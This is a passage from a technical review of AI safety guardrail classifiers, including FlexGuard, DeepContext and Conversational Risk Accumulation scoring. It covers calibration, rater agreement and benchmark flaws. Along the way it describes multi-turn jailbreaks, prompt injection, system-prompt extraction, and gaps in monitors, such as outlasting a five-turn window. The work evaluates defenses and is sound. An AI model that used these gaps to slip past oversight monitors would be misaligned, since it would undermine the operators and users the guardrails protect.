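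However, much of Qwen3Guard's drop comes from the effect of the base rate on F1. Half of the prompts are harmful under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one, which lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. A classifier with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% under both standards would have an F1 of 83% under the strict one and 71% under the loose one. That would account for 12 of the 16 points. The same calculation for FlexGuard gives an F1 of about 72% under the loose standard, but its actual F1 was 78.3%, so its risk score does seem to help separate high-severity prompts from moderate ones.

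The comparison also favours FlexGuard in other ways. Ding and colleagues used the same rubric to draft FlexBench's labels and to score FlexGuard's training data, so the model was trained on the test's definition of severity. GPT-5 received identical instructions for the strict and moderate standards, so it could not distinguish between them. Threshold tuning sometimes made the rival models worse. On replies under the moderate standard, WildGuard's F1 fell from 77.5% as released to 54.5% after tuning, the score it would get by flagging everything. The paper reports that FlexGuard beats GPT-5 by 9.64% on replies, but the F1 scores behind that claim are 80.3% and 77.4%, a relative difference of 3.7%. On public test sets with one fixed standard, FlexGuard averaged 84.0% on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard in its looser setting.

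Adjusting the threshold on a single score is enough only for operators who rank messages in the same order and differ on where to set the cutoff. Many operators rank messages differently. For example, a crisis service has to let people talk about suicide and may want to refuse betting tips, while a poker site wants roughly the opposite. A separate threshold for each category would help, and FlexGuard makes this possible because its output names the category.

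Another approach is to give the guardrail model the operator's written policy. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that a model trained this way followed the active policy 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model. But a model may not apply the rules it is given. The experiments in *LPG* (2026) deleted the one rule that each unsafe example broke, which made the example acceptable. A specialised guardrail model changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases, while a small general model did so in 64%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in a model that cited the correct clause more than 90% of the time but barely changed its verdict when that clause was replaced with a permissive one. FlexGuard's threshold is a cruder control than a written policy, but moving it always has an effect.

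### Whether 60 always means the same thing

Ding and colleagues call their score calibrated. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 60% of the messages that score 0.6 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of harmful cases, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of 0.

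Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested a small version of Qwen3Guard on three sets of prompts. Its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.97 on all three, but its calibration error was 0.085 on WildGuard's data, 0.277 on Aegis and 0.474 on a set of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. The AUROC was highest on the prompt injections, even though calibration was worst there. An operator who treated the score as a probability would have been roughly right on WildGuard's data and badly wrong on the prompt injections.

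In FlexGuard, "calibration" refers instead to rescaling training scores and tuning thresholds. The score is supposed to express severity, so a 60 does not mean 60% of anything. The equivalent test would be to collect messages that score about 60 in different categories and ask people whether they are equally bad. Ding and colleagues did not run this test. They showed that Doubao's scores rise with human severity ratings (a rank correlation of 0.83 on prompts, where 1 is a perfect match in order), which supports the ranking of the training scores but does not establish what any one score means.

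The same score may not mean the same thing in every category of the rubric. The rubric assigns 95–100 to a call to physically eliminate a group of people, and also to the question "What is your prompt?", which it treats as an attempt to steal a model's secrets. Repeating a doubtful box-office figure gets 25–30, as does saying that one is angry enough to hit someone. An operator who uses one threshold for all categories treats the examples in each pair as equally risky, probably without knowing it.

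Ding and colleagues tested only English, so it is unknown whether a score of 60 means the same in German. Evidence from other guardrail models suggests that this depends on the model. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated instructions to AI agents and had guardrail models judge the same steps again. The results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change, but the false positive rate of Nemotron 3.5, a smaller model, rose by 2.4 percentage points in German and French and by 4.1 in Turkish. On the million sessions in the earlier example, an increase of 4.1 points would add about 41,000 false flags.

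Changing the field has a larger effect. Sadhu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on cases of regulatory compliance, such as breaches of data protection rules. Its F1 was 0.158 at its own threshold and 0.804 after they reset the threshold with ten pairs of labelled examples. As with ShieldGemma, the problem was the threshold. A bad threshold can also send reviewers too many cases. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases alone and send the rest for review. On three new test sets, the model decided only 34–42% alone, so the share needing review was about three times what was planned.

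Better training reduces the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a model that compares how well each label explains the whole text. Its calibration error was 0.088, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. They also found that existing models became very confident as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even in a harmless question about a fictional character. Messoudi and Mansar leave the model unchanged. They test each candidate threshold on a labelled sample and keep only those that pass a statistical check on how much harm they let through. Simpler methods exceeded the limit in roughly half of their settings, compared with 7.8% for theirs. The guarantee holds only if the sample resembles the operator's traffic. In most of their test sets about half of the cases were positive, whereas an operator with 1 harmful session in 1,000 would meet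 a 5% limit by letting everything through.

### Severity and likelihood

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters for its Gemini models return two scores, one for the probability that a text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Either can be high while the other is low. In the sample output, a blocked reply has a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. API users can set the filter to use both scores, but the settings page in Google's web console uses only probability.

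Merging the two numbers loses information that the operator needs. Suppose a clinic's assistant multiplies severity, from 0 to 100, by likelihood and receives these messages:

- A man writes that he is finishing his wife's leftover antibiotics to treat a cough. He is almost certainly misusing medicine, and the harm is moderate: 50 × 0.9 = 45.
- A woman asks how many of her heart tablets would be dangerous. She may have taken a second dose by mistake, may only be curious, or may be thinking of an overdose. If the chance of serious danger is one in two, the sum is 90 × 0.5 = 45.

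The man needs a standard reply telling him to stop and ask a pharmacist, and no reviewer has to see it. The woman needs someone to ask her straight away whether she has taken any, because her answer would settle most of the doubt. With a threshold of 40 the clinic would treat both as emergencies, and with 50 it would ignore both. If it had separate numbers for severity and likelihood, it could assign a person to any case with a severity above 80 and a likelihood above 0.2, and automate replies to the moderate ones.

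FlexGuard is meant to score only severity, but its rubric also uses evidence of how likely harm is. Clear intent raises the score and vague wording lowers it, so the woman's question would lose points for being ambiguous. A prompt in the moderate band starts at 50 and can gain 8 points for concentration, 3 for a major risk factor and 3 for filling most of the text. The resulting 64 is above the loose threshold, which was supposed to let moderate prompts through. The model also does not strictly follow the rubric's arithmetic. In the example that Ding and colleagues chose to display, it reached 94 from a base of 80, but the rubric has no base of 80.

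### How closely people agree on degrees of harm

All of these scores are ultimately based on human judgement, and people agree only moderately about degrees of harm. The table shows the main measurements of agreement, given as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two raters. For both, 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| What people rated | Agreement |
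|---|---|
| Harmfulness of chatbot replies, five-point scale (2025) | 0.80 |
| Harmfulness of prompts about disability (2026) | 0.63 |
| Severity of the same prompts (2026) | 0.43–0.56 |
| Borderline prompts, reduced to safe or harmful (2026) | 0.55 |
| Potential of social media posts to cause offline harm (2024) | 0.25, then 0.53 after clearer guidelines |
| Severity of possible harms from AI applications (2024) | 0.09 |
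| Likelihood of the same harms (2024) | 0.14 |

Agreement was highest in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), ranging from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on which chatbot had written the replies. It was lowest in *Farsight* (2024), whose raters judged hypothetical harms rather than actual messages. The low figures are still a reason for caution about replacing one score with two, because people who cannot agree on severity or likelihood cannot supply labels for either. Agreement improved in *HarmPot* (2024), the study of social media posts, which shows that better guidelines help, though its researchers decided not to push for agreement beyond 0.53.

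Most disagreement is between neighbouring grades. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters often split between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful" and almost never between the two ends of the scale. These small disagreements can still change a verdict, because a threshold separates neighbouring grades. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six students rate difficult prompts on a four-point scale, then merged the grades into safe and harmful. The kappa of 0.55 means that two raters would disagree on more than one prompt in five if the two labels were about equally common. Their labels also differed from the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts. The prompts came from WildGuard's dataset, which supplied part of FlexGuard's training data, and FlexGuard's rescaling uses those original labels to decide which side of 40 each text falls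 on.

Ding and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed on FlexBench. The annotators corrected a language model's suggestions, which has the same drawback as it did in Choi and colleagues' test. If careful raters often differ by one band, which is 20 points wide, the difference between a 55 and a 62 means very little. The score can still distinguish a 20 from an 80, so it is useful for deciding which flagged messages a reviewer opens first.

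Averaging more raters makes a finer scale steadier, but the average still depends on who the raters are. In *DisaBench* (2026), the study of disability harms, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, yet one rater's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own disability. An operator's choice of raters to label its test messages therefore also affects how strict its thresholds will be.

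## DeepContext: scoring every turn with a recurrent network

FlexGuard scores one prompt or one reply, so a user who spreads a harmful request over several innocuous messages may never cross its threshold. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar et al., 2026) presents a detector for such conversations. It gives a new score after every turn and carries forward a fixed-size memory instead of the earlier text. It looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. On the team's own test, it outperformed every system it was compared with by a wide margin, including models many times its size. The team attributes this to the memory but reports no test of the detector without it.

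### From message to score

An encoder, a language model that reads text but does not write it, first converts the message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Learned weights give more influence to the words that tend to matter in an attack. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), written by two members of the DeepContext team, described this design the year before, in classifiers of about 400 million parameters that judge one text at a time.

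A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network for sequences, then updates the memory. This memory, the hidden state, is a list of 2,048 numbers. After each turn the new state is a blend of the old state and a candidate that takes in the new message:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ

Here hₜ is the state after turn t, hₜ₋₁ is the state one turn earlier, and cₜ is the candidate. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The update gate, zₜ, is a list of values between 0 and 1. Where a value is close to 0, the old number survives almost unchanged, and where it is close to 1, the candidate replaces it. The network computes the gate afresh at every turn:

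zₜ = σ(W eₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

In this formula, eₜ is the new embedding, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W, U and b are values the network learned in training. A similar gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, so the network can drop a subject the user has left.

Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers is 0.8 after a worrying message. If the next candidate is 0.1 and the gate is 0.1, the number becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. After ten turns with the gate at 0.1, about 35% of the original 0.8 is left, compared with about 90% if the gate were 0.01. How long a warning sign lasts therefore depends on gates that nobody sets by hand, and Albrethsen and colleagues do not report measuring this duration.

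Finally, a classifier takes the hidden state and the current embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1. It receives the embedding directly because blending a turn into the state can smooth out a spike in risk. With a gate of 0.1, an openly dangerous message would move the state only a tenth of the way towards the candidate, and a classifier that used only the state might miss it. The embedding also lets the detector score the opening message of a conversation, when there is no history. However, the classifier might learn to rely on the latest message and make little use of the memory.

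The team trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The training method concentrates on hard cases by multiplying the usual penalty for each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. An example with p = 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual weight, and one with p = 0.5 counts for 25%. The resulting score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a real conversation is malicious, because far fewer than a fifth of real conversations are attacks.

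### Speed, and two figures for one rival

A compact memory is useful partly because it reduces computation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih et al., 2026) gives the example of a transcript of 24 turns, each 256 tokens (word fragments) long, for a total of 6,144 tokens. Standard language models compare every token with every other, which takes about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Processing the turns separately takes about 1.6 million. DeepContext processes only the newest turn.

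DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a data-centre graphics card, and the team reports the same time on a much smaller card. On an ordinary processor it takes 474 milliseconds. The cloud services are slower than DeepContext on a graphics card, partly because the request has to cross a network. AWS's filter took 235 milliseconds, almost exactly the time recorded for its guardrail in AWS's own sample log.

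The comparison with IBM's Granite Guardian is less clear. The paper's table of delays gives 125 milliseconds per turn, but its discussion gives 1,430 and calls the model unusable for live chat. The paper does not explain the difference. DeepContext is about 7 times as fast by the first figure and 75 times as fast by the second. Users would hardly notice the shorter delay but would notice the longer one, so the claim that large guardrail models are too slow depends on which figure is right.

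### 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations

The test set has 1,010 conversations. The 210 attacks come equally from six public collections, some written by people trying to break models and some generated by software. The 800 harmless conversations come equally from four collections, which cover general chat, function calling (in which a model operates other software), instruction following, and exchanges with a helpful assistant.

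The table below gives the results. The paper reports precision but not false positive rates, so the rates in the table are calculated from precision and recall.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 3.5% | 4.24 |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.67 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.67 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.03 |
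| GPT-5 Nano | 0.65 | 55% | 3.4% | 5.73 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.62 | 61% | 9.8% | 5.27 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 54% | 8.3% | 4.56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 36% | 1.8% | 3.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.09 |
| AWS prompt-attack filter | 0.38 | 40% | 19% | 5.61 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 11% | 1.8% | 8.00 |

Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 0.34. AWS's filter barely beat that, and Microsoft's did worse. DeepContext's lead is too large to be luck. With 210 attacks, the margin of error puts its recall between about 77% and 87%, well above the next best recall of 61%.

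The test's design is a bigger concern than its size. All four authors work for Highflame, which sells AI security software and seems to be a new name for Javelin, the company behind *JavelinGuard*. They chose the competing systems, the settings and the conversations. This is common in the field, but it makes the test's details more important.

Three of the ten test sources also supplied training data. The team says it kept the test conversations out of training, but conversations from the same source tend to be similar, especially if the same software generated them. The shared sources account for 70 of the attacks and 200 of the harmless conversations. There may be more overlap, since the training sets named in the paper make up only 39% of the training data and the rest is proprietary.

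The published figures limit how much this could affect recall. DeepContext caught about 174 attacks. Even if it caught all 70 from the familiar sources, it must have caught about 104 of the other 140, or 74%. No rival exceeded 61% on the whole set. Familiar sources may therefore have inflated the lead, but they probably don't account for all of it. Results for each source would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

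Conversation length may also have helped. The median attack has 7 turns and the longest has 49, while the median harmless conversation has 4 and the longest has 18. A detector that flagged one turn in ten at random would flag 52% of seven-turn conversations and 34% of four-turn ones, so it would seem to have some skill. A network that updates a state at every turn could also learn, in effect, to count turns. Mishra and colleagues found a similar difference in length in conversations based on CoSafe, a public collection, and for that reason did not use them for their main comparison. CoSafe is one of DeepContext's training sets.

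### The jobs the cloud services do

Azure Prompt Shield had a recall of only 11%, but Microsoft did not build it for these attacks. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page lists four classes of user attack that the product recognises, such as telling the model to ignore its rules or giving it a persona that has none. The list does not include gradual escalation over several turns. Microsoft's programming reference, *Content Safety Service*, shows the check for prompt attacks as a separate operation within a wider service for detecting harmful content. An operator who wanted both kinds of protection would call both, but Albrethsen and colleagues appear to have tested only the shield.

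However, Microsoft's own descriptions undercut this defence. Microsoft states in its *Quickstart* that the product is meant to block "harmful or policy-violating user prompts", and on the main page it describes the shield stopping a health assistant from giving unsafe medical advice. A hospital that read those pages could reasonably expect the shield to cover more than the four classes.

The team's second test suggests the same confusion about scope. JailbreakBench consists of single prompts, some harmful and some harmless but on similar themes. Prompt Shield caught none of the harmful ones and AWS's filter caught 4%. Such low rates would be expected from products that look for attempts to override a model's instructions, since these requests are merely harmful. In 2025, Datta and Rajasekar complained that existing detectors treat harmful content as jailbreaking, but they and their colleagues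 trained DeepContext only to separate safe from unsafe, which merges the two again.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that the service inspects each prompt and reply separately and keeps no conversation history. Operators can choose among three sensitivity levels, and Albrethsen and colleagues do not report which one they used.

AWS's filter also has several strength settings, and the paper does not name the one used. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer's instructions to a model can resemble an attack, so developers should tag the user's words to mark what the filter should check. With some ways of calling the service, the filter checks nothing if the tags are missing. The filter was evidently running in this test, because it flagged 19% of the harmless conversations. Some of those false positives may come from the function-calling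 and instruction-following sets, whose messages could look like developers' instructions.

The cloud services' figures are therefore a good reason not to rely on any of them alone to stop gradual attacks. However, they don't reliably show which vendor has the better classifier, because each service ran at one undisclosed setting and a different threshold can change recall several times over, as it did for ShieldGemma.

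### The last five turns or the whole transcript

Albrethsen and colleagues also tested whether large models do better with more of the conversation. They gave four models either the full transcript so far or only the last five turns.

| Model | F1, full transcript | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

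None of the four models did better with the full transcript, and Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse. The team attributes this to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious phrases count for less among many harmless ones. The differences would probably be larger on longer conversations, because at least half of the harmless conversations have four turns or fewer, so the models received the same text both times.

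Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the same pattern on one model but not on another, using a different kind of detector. It measures how a message would change a language model's internal settings and compares that change with the one produced by known harmful requests. They applied it to windows of various lengths, took the highest score in each conversation, and compared this with scoring the whole history at once. On Meta's Llama 3.1, scoring each user message alone worked best, and longer windows did steadily worse. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the full history worked best, but the detector was still close to chance. Dilution therefore depends on the model. Mishra and colleagues also report near-perfect AUROC for systems that read full transcripts, though they tested them on synthetic conversations like those in the training data.

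An attacker can also exploit a window by waiting until the incriminating turns have left it. A five-turn window was the better choice for these four models on this test, and it also costs less to run, but it may not be the right length for longer conversations.

### Is it the memory?

The paper's main conclusion is that a compact detector with a memory can beat far larger models without one. On this test, DeepContext's F1 was 0.84, against 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The paper's discussion quotes 0.42 for Llama Guard 4, its worse result with the full transcript. The published dimensions imply about 70 million parameters for the GRU, so the whole detector has roughly half a billion if its encoder is the size of those in *JavelinGuard*.

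However, size was also a poor predictor of performance among the rival models. Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, the smallest at 86 million parameters, tied for second place with a model of 8 billion. The team did not test any very large models. Its largest guardrail model had 12 billion parameters, and GPT-5 Nano is the smallest of its family. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler compared their own small detector with much stronger models on 14,038 conversations. Their detector had the highest F1, at 0.94, compared with 0.72 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 0.77 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.87 for Opus 4.7. Its lead over a capable general model was therefore 0.07, not 0.33, and each newer Claude model had narrowed it.

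The more serious gap is that the published results don't isolate the effect of the memory. DeepContext also differs from its rivals in its encoder, training data and classifier, and any of these could explain its lead. The obvious test is to run the same detector with the hidden state reset to zero before every turn. A drop in recall from 83% to 60% would show that the lead comes from the memory, while a drop to only 80% would mean that DeepContext is mostly a good classifier of single messages.

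JailbreakBench gives some reason to suspect the latter. Each case is a single message, so there is no history to remember, yet DeepContext still came first with an F1 of 0.98, ahead of Qwen3Guard at 0.88. It beat Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, the runner-up in the multi-turn test, by 0.39 in F1, compared with 0.17 in that test.

The multi-turn attacks also can't all have depended on context. Model Armor, which keeps no history, caught 54% of them. If the team called it in the documented way, more than half of the attacks contain at least one message that looks bad by itself. In one of the paper's two sample conversations, the user's messages score 0.11, 0.01, 0.15 and then 0.86. The score jumps at the fourth message, which would worry most readers who had seen nothing else. One example proves little, but the authors chose it to illustrate gradual drift.

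Hu and colleagues ran the missing kind of experiment on their own detector, which summarises each turn separately and then relates the summaries using a small network. When they replaced that network with a plain average of the turns, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that relating turns to each other helps. It is weaker evidence for DeepContext's design, because their detector keeps a summary of each of the last 24 turns and can look back at individual words, whereas DeepContext has to fit everything into one list of numbers.

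### An alarm on turn four

DeepContext raised its first alarm after 4.24 turns on average. Qwen3Guard took only 3.12, but it caught 36% of the attacks, and the team reasonably suspects these were the obvious ones. The average seems to cover only the attacks each detector caught, which can make a worse detector look faster. Suppose one detector catches two blatant attacks on turn 2 and misses eight others, while a second catches the same two on turn 2 and the other eight on turn 5. Their averages are 2.0 and 4.4, although the second is never later than the first.

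The average also leaves out when the harm happened. An alarm on turn 4 can prevent a harmful reply on turn 6 but not one on turn 3. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, propose measuring the lead instead, which is the turn on which the model first complies minus the turn of the first alarm. On three sets of attacks, the five guardrail models that judged each turn alone had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89 turns, so their alarms typically came after the harmful reply. SafeDream, which accumulates evidence across turns, had a lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns.

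SafeDream's accumulator is simpler than a GRU. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that can never fall below zero. If harmless turns average 0.05 and a user's turns keep scoring 0.12, each turn adds about 0.95. With an alarm at 4.5, the system would flag the conversation on the fifth turn, though no single message scored above 0.12. A reviewer can check that sum by hand. (SafeDream also simulates possible continuations of the conversation when the total is close to the limit, and most of its early warning comes from this.)

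An alarm can also come too early. In the paper's other sample conversation, DeepContext blocked a user for asking "Who do you think I am?", with a score of 0.541. The user's next message was plainly manipulative, so the test would count this as an early success, but plenty of harmless users ask chatbots the same thing. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target, the first turn at which the model's next reply would give the user enough to cause harm. They labelled that turn in their attack conversations and paired these with similar-looking harmless ones, so a detector loses marks for stopping someone too soon or too late. Nobody has published DeepContext's results on a test of this kind.

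### Two flags in a hundred

In the test about one conversation in five was an attack, which is why DeepContext's precision was 86%. On the million sessions used earlier, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same error rates give:

- Correct flags: 83% of 1,000, or 830.
- False flags: 3.5% of 999,000, or about 35,000.
- Precision: 830 / 35,800, or about 2.3%.

Reviewers would need about 3,000 hours to check DeepContext's flags at five minutes each. The other models' precision would be no better, at about 1.2% for Llama-Prompt-Guard-2 and 2.0% for Qwen3Guard. DeepContext's queue would be twice as long as Qwen3Guard's, with almost as high a share of false alarms, but it would contain 830 real attacks instead of 360.

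DeepContext would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, or one harmless conversation in 1,200, for half of its flags to be right. A test with 800 harmless conversations is too small to confirm a rate that low, because even if the detector had flagged none of them, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.4%.

The rate on real traffic may well be higher than 3.5%. Only the general-chat quarter of the harmless set comes from a large log of real people's conversations with chatbots, and the team did not pick any of the conversations for resembling an attack. Sheta and colleagues' detector, for example, had an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written on subjects such as cooking and travel, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations chosen to match the attacks in length. The threshold they had set on the synthetic conversations flagged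 more than 90% of the real ones. DeepContext is a different kind of detector and has seen more varied data, so its performance is unlikely to fall that far. But Albrethsen and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes mistakes complicated function calls for attacks, and a company whose assistant operates other software all day would see many such calls.

Only about 2% of flags are correct, so blocking is hard to justify. The team suggests milder responses for future versions, such as restricting the assistant's access to databases as the score rises, or asking a person to confirm. These would suit the error rates much better.

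The paper also recommends the hidden state to regulated industries as a compact audit trail, so that they don't have to store and read large volumes of text. That would be good for privacy, but a reviewer cannot tell from 2,048 numbers why the system flagged a patient. If a clinic kept the numbers and deleted the conversation, its staff could not find the two real cases among every hundred flags.

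## Conversational Risk Accumulation: scoring a whole session

A session score made of a few named measurements could be more useful to reviewers than DeepContext's 2,048 numbers. Mishra and colleagues propose such a score and call the problem it addresses Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). The score rises when a conversation moves away from its opening topic, when the assistant's replies gradually reveal sensitive details, and when the assistant refuses less often. They also trained a small network, CRA-Net, on the same measurements. The score and the network both looked nearly perfect on one dataset but much weaker on fairer ones, for reasons that apply to almost any session score a vendor might offer.

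### Harm that no single turn contains

Someone might ask a company's assistant what a colleague's job is, which office she works in, what hours she keeps and where she parks. A courier might ask any one of these questions, but a stalker could use the answers together to work out where to wait for her. The session shows Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) if a stateful score, which uses the conversation history, crosses its threshold and a stateless score does not.

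Whether a session qualifies therefore depends on the classifier as well as the conversation. If an operator installs a better turn-level classifier that flags the parking question, the same session no longer qualifies. To check a benchmark against the definition, researchers would have to run a harm classifier on every turn, and Mishra and colleagues don't report doing so. Their turn-by-turn baselines measure only drift from the topic, and their guardrail models take whole transcripts as input. An ordinary moderation API might have flagged individual turns in some of their harmful sessions.

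Averaging turn scores cannot flag a session in which every turn scores below the threshold, because an average is never higher than the highest score in it. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that giving later turns more weight doesn't help. If every turn scores 0.5, the weighted average stays at 0.5 however many turns there are, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's method takes the highest turn score and adds as much as 0.45, in proportion to the share of turns that score above zero, with bonuses for patterns such as steadily rising scores. Four turns at 0.5 then give a session score of 0.95.

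Corll's software searches for set phrases, so it needs no language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of which were real. The recall is less convincing than the false positive rate, because Corll built most of the attacks from phrases in the same categories that the software searches for. It caught none of the attacks in two collections written in ordinary language. Adding up turn scores helps only if some turns score above zero, and the questions about the colleague might all score zero.

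### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues measure how the conversation changes. To measure drift, their software computes one embedding of the opening request and another of a summary of the conversation at the current turn. It then compares the two:

S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, so S₁ is 0 if the topic has not changed, about 1 if the topics are unrelated, and 2 at most. The software halves S₁ to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

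The disclosure signal records what the assistant's replies have revealed about each person, organisation or place. Each detail has a weight for its sensitivity: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For each person k, wₖ is the total weight of the details revealed so far, and aₖ is the share of that person's possible details that they make up:

S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ (maximum wₖ)

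Squaring the share gives the last few details much more weight than the first few, which reflects the reasonable view that a nearly complete profile is far more dangerous than a name and a job title.

The refusal signal, S₃, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the assistant's refusals over the last few turns, with the sign reversed so that it is positive when refusals are becoming rarer. A function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and a constant κ sets how sharply it responds. The session score is the weighted sum:

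CRA = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

The default settings issue a warning at 0.45. Mishra and colleagues chose them using simulated conversations and advise operators to adjust them. A company that holds personnel records, for example, should give more weight to disclosures.

### One score by hand

Suppose a user asks about the colleague over seven turns, and the assistant declines in the first three and answers in the last four. The company lists six details for each employee, with weights that add up to 0.95: name and employer (public), role (internal), office and working hours (confidential), and contact details (restricted). By the seventh turn the assistant has revealed all of these except her contact details.

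- Drift: the cosine is 0.4, so S₁ is 0.6 and half of it is 0.30. Multiplied by 0.35, it contributes 0.105.
- Disclosures: the revealed details weigh 0.60 and make up five-sixths of the list, so S₂ = 0.60 × (5/6)² / 0.95 = 0.439. Multiplied by 0.45, it contributes 0.197.
- Refusals: the line through 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 falls by 0.214 per turn, so S₃ = 0.214. If κ is 5, σ gives 0.745. Multiplied by 0.20, it contributes 0.149.

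The total is 0.451, just enough for a warning. But Mishra and colleagues list no default for κ, and with κ at 1 the total is 0.413, too low for a warning about the colleague.

The formula also gives harmless conversations a raised score. If the assistant's refusals don't change, S₃ is 0 and σ gives 0.5, so the conversation starts at 0.10 whatever its topic. A one-turn session has no trend in refusals, so it should start at 0.10 too, but in one dataset no one-turn session scored above 0.018. The software apparently computes something different from the formula.

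The disclosure signal can also fall when the assistant reveals more. If the sum covers everyone mentioned so far, each new person increases the maximum in the denominator. For example, if the assistant now names the colleague's manager, S₂ drops from 0.44 to 0.22. Mishra and colleagues' claim that the signal never falls while new details keep coming holds only if no new person enters the conversation.

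### What counts as a refusal

The refusal indicator has two opposite definitions. One sentence assigns 1 to a reply that complies and 0 to a reply that refuses or hedges. A few lines later, the same symbol is called a refusal indicator, so 1 means a refusal. The formula works as intended only with the second definition. An engineer who followed the first would build a detector that gives a session a lower risk score when the assistant complies. The conversation about the colleague would then score 0.353 instead of 0.451.

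The software finds refusals by searching for keywords. Mishra and colleagues compared this method with Llama Guard 3's judgements on 200 excerpts, and the two agreed on only 11.5% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.00, and they had required 0.7 to treat the two as interchangeable. They still kept the keyword search so that others could reproduce their results.

The check does not show which method is wrong. Agreement of 11.5% is well below the 50% expected from two coin tosses, but kappa adjusts for how often each method used each label. Both figures make sense if one method gave almost every excerpt the same label and the other gave almost every excerpt the opposite one. The two methods also measure different things, since Llama Guard judges whether text is unsafe, and a polite refusal is usually safe.

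Even a perfect refusal detector might find little gradual erosion of refusals over a conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how leading models respond to sustained pressure, looked at conversations in which the attack failed. The models' replies varied at first and then settled into refusal, without eroding gradually. It is still unclear what happens in attacks that succeed. Refusals can also become rarer for good reasons. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose may get a refusal, explain where she works, and then get an answer.

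### A dataset that a turn counter could solve

Mishra and colleagues ran their first test on a public collection of 1,800 conversations derived from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). *CoSafe* took 100 harmful prompts in each of 14 categories and used GPT-4 to expand each one into a three-turn dialogue. The last question in each dialogue refers back to something said earlier, so it looks milder on its own. Mishra and colleagues treated 750 gradual attacks as positives and the other 1,050 conversations as negatives.

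The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999. But every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so counting user turns, without using the text, gave an AUROC of 1.0.

The comparison group also included many direct attacks made in a single message. A judge looking for harm would find it in both groups, which probably explains why GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, had an AUROC of only 0.659 when it read the transcripts.

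Mishra and colleagues then compared the 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations of the same length from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. The weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning a harmless conversation outscored an attack about 92% of the time. They attribute this to the drift signal, which responds to any change of subject. A conversation that moves from a recipe to a cover letter drifts a long way, while an attacker who wants one thing tends to stay close to it. In an earlier check, the threshold that had worked on CoSafe, 0.018, flagged all 120 harmless conversations.

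### CRA-Bench and its templates

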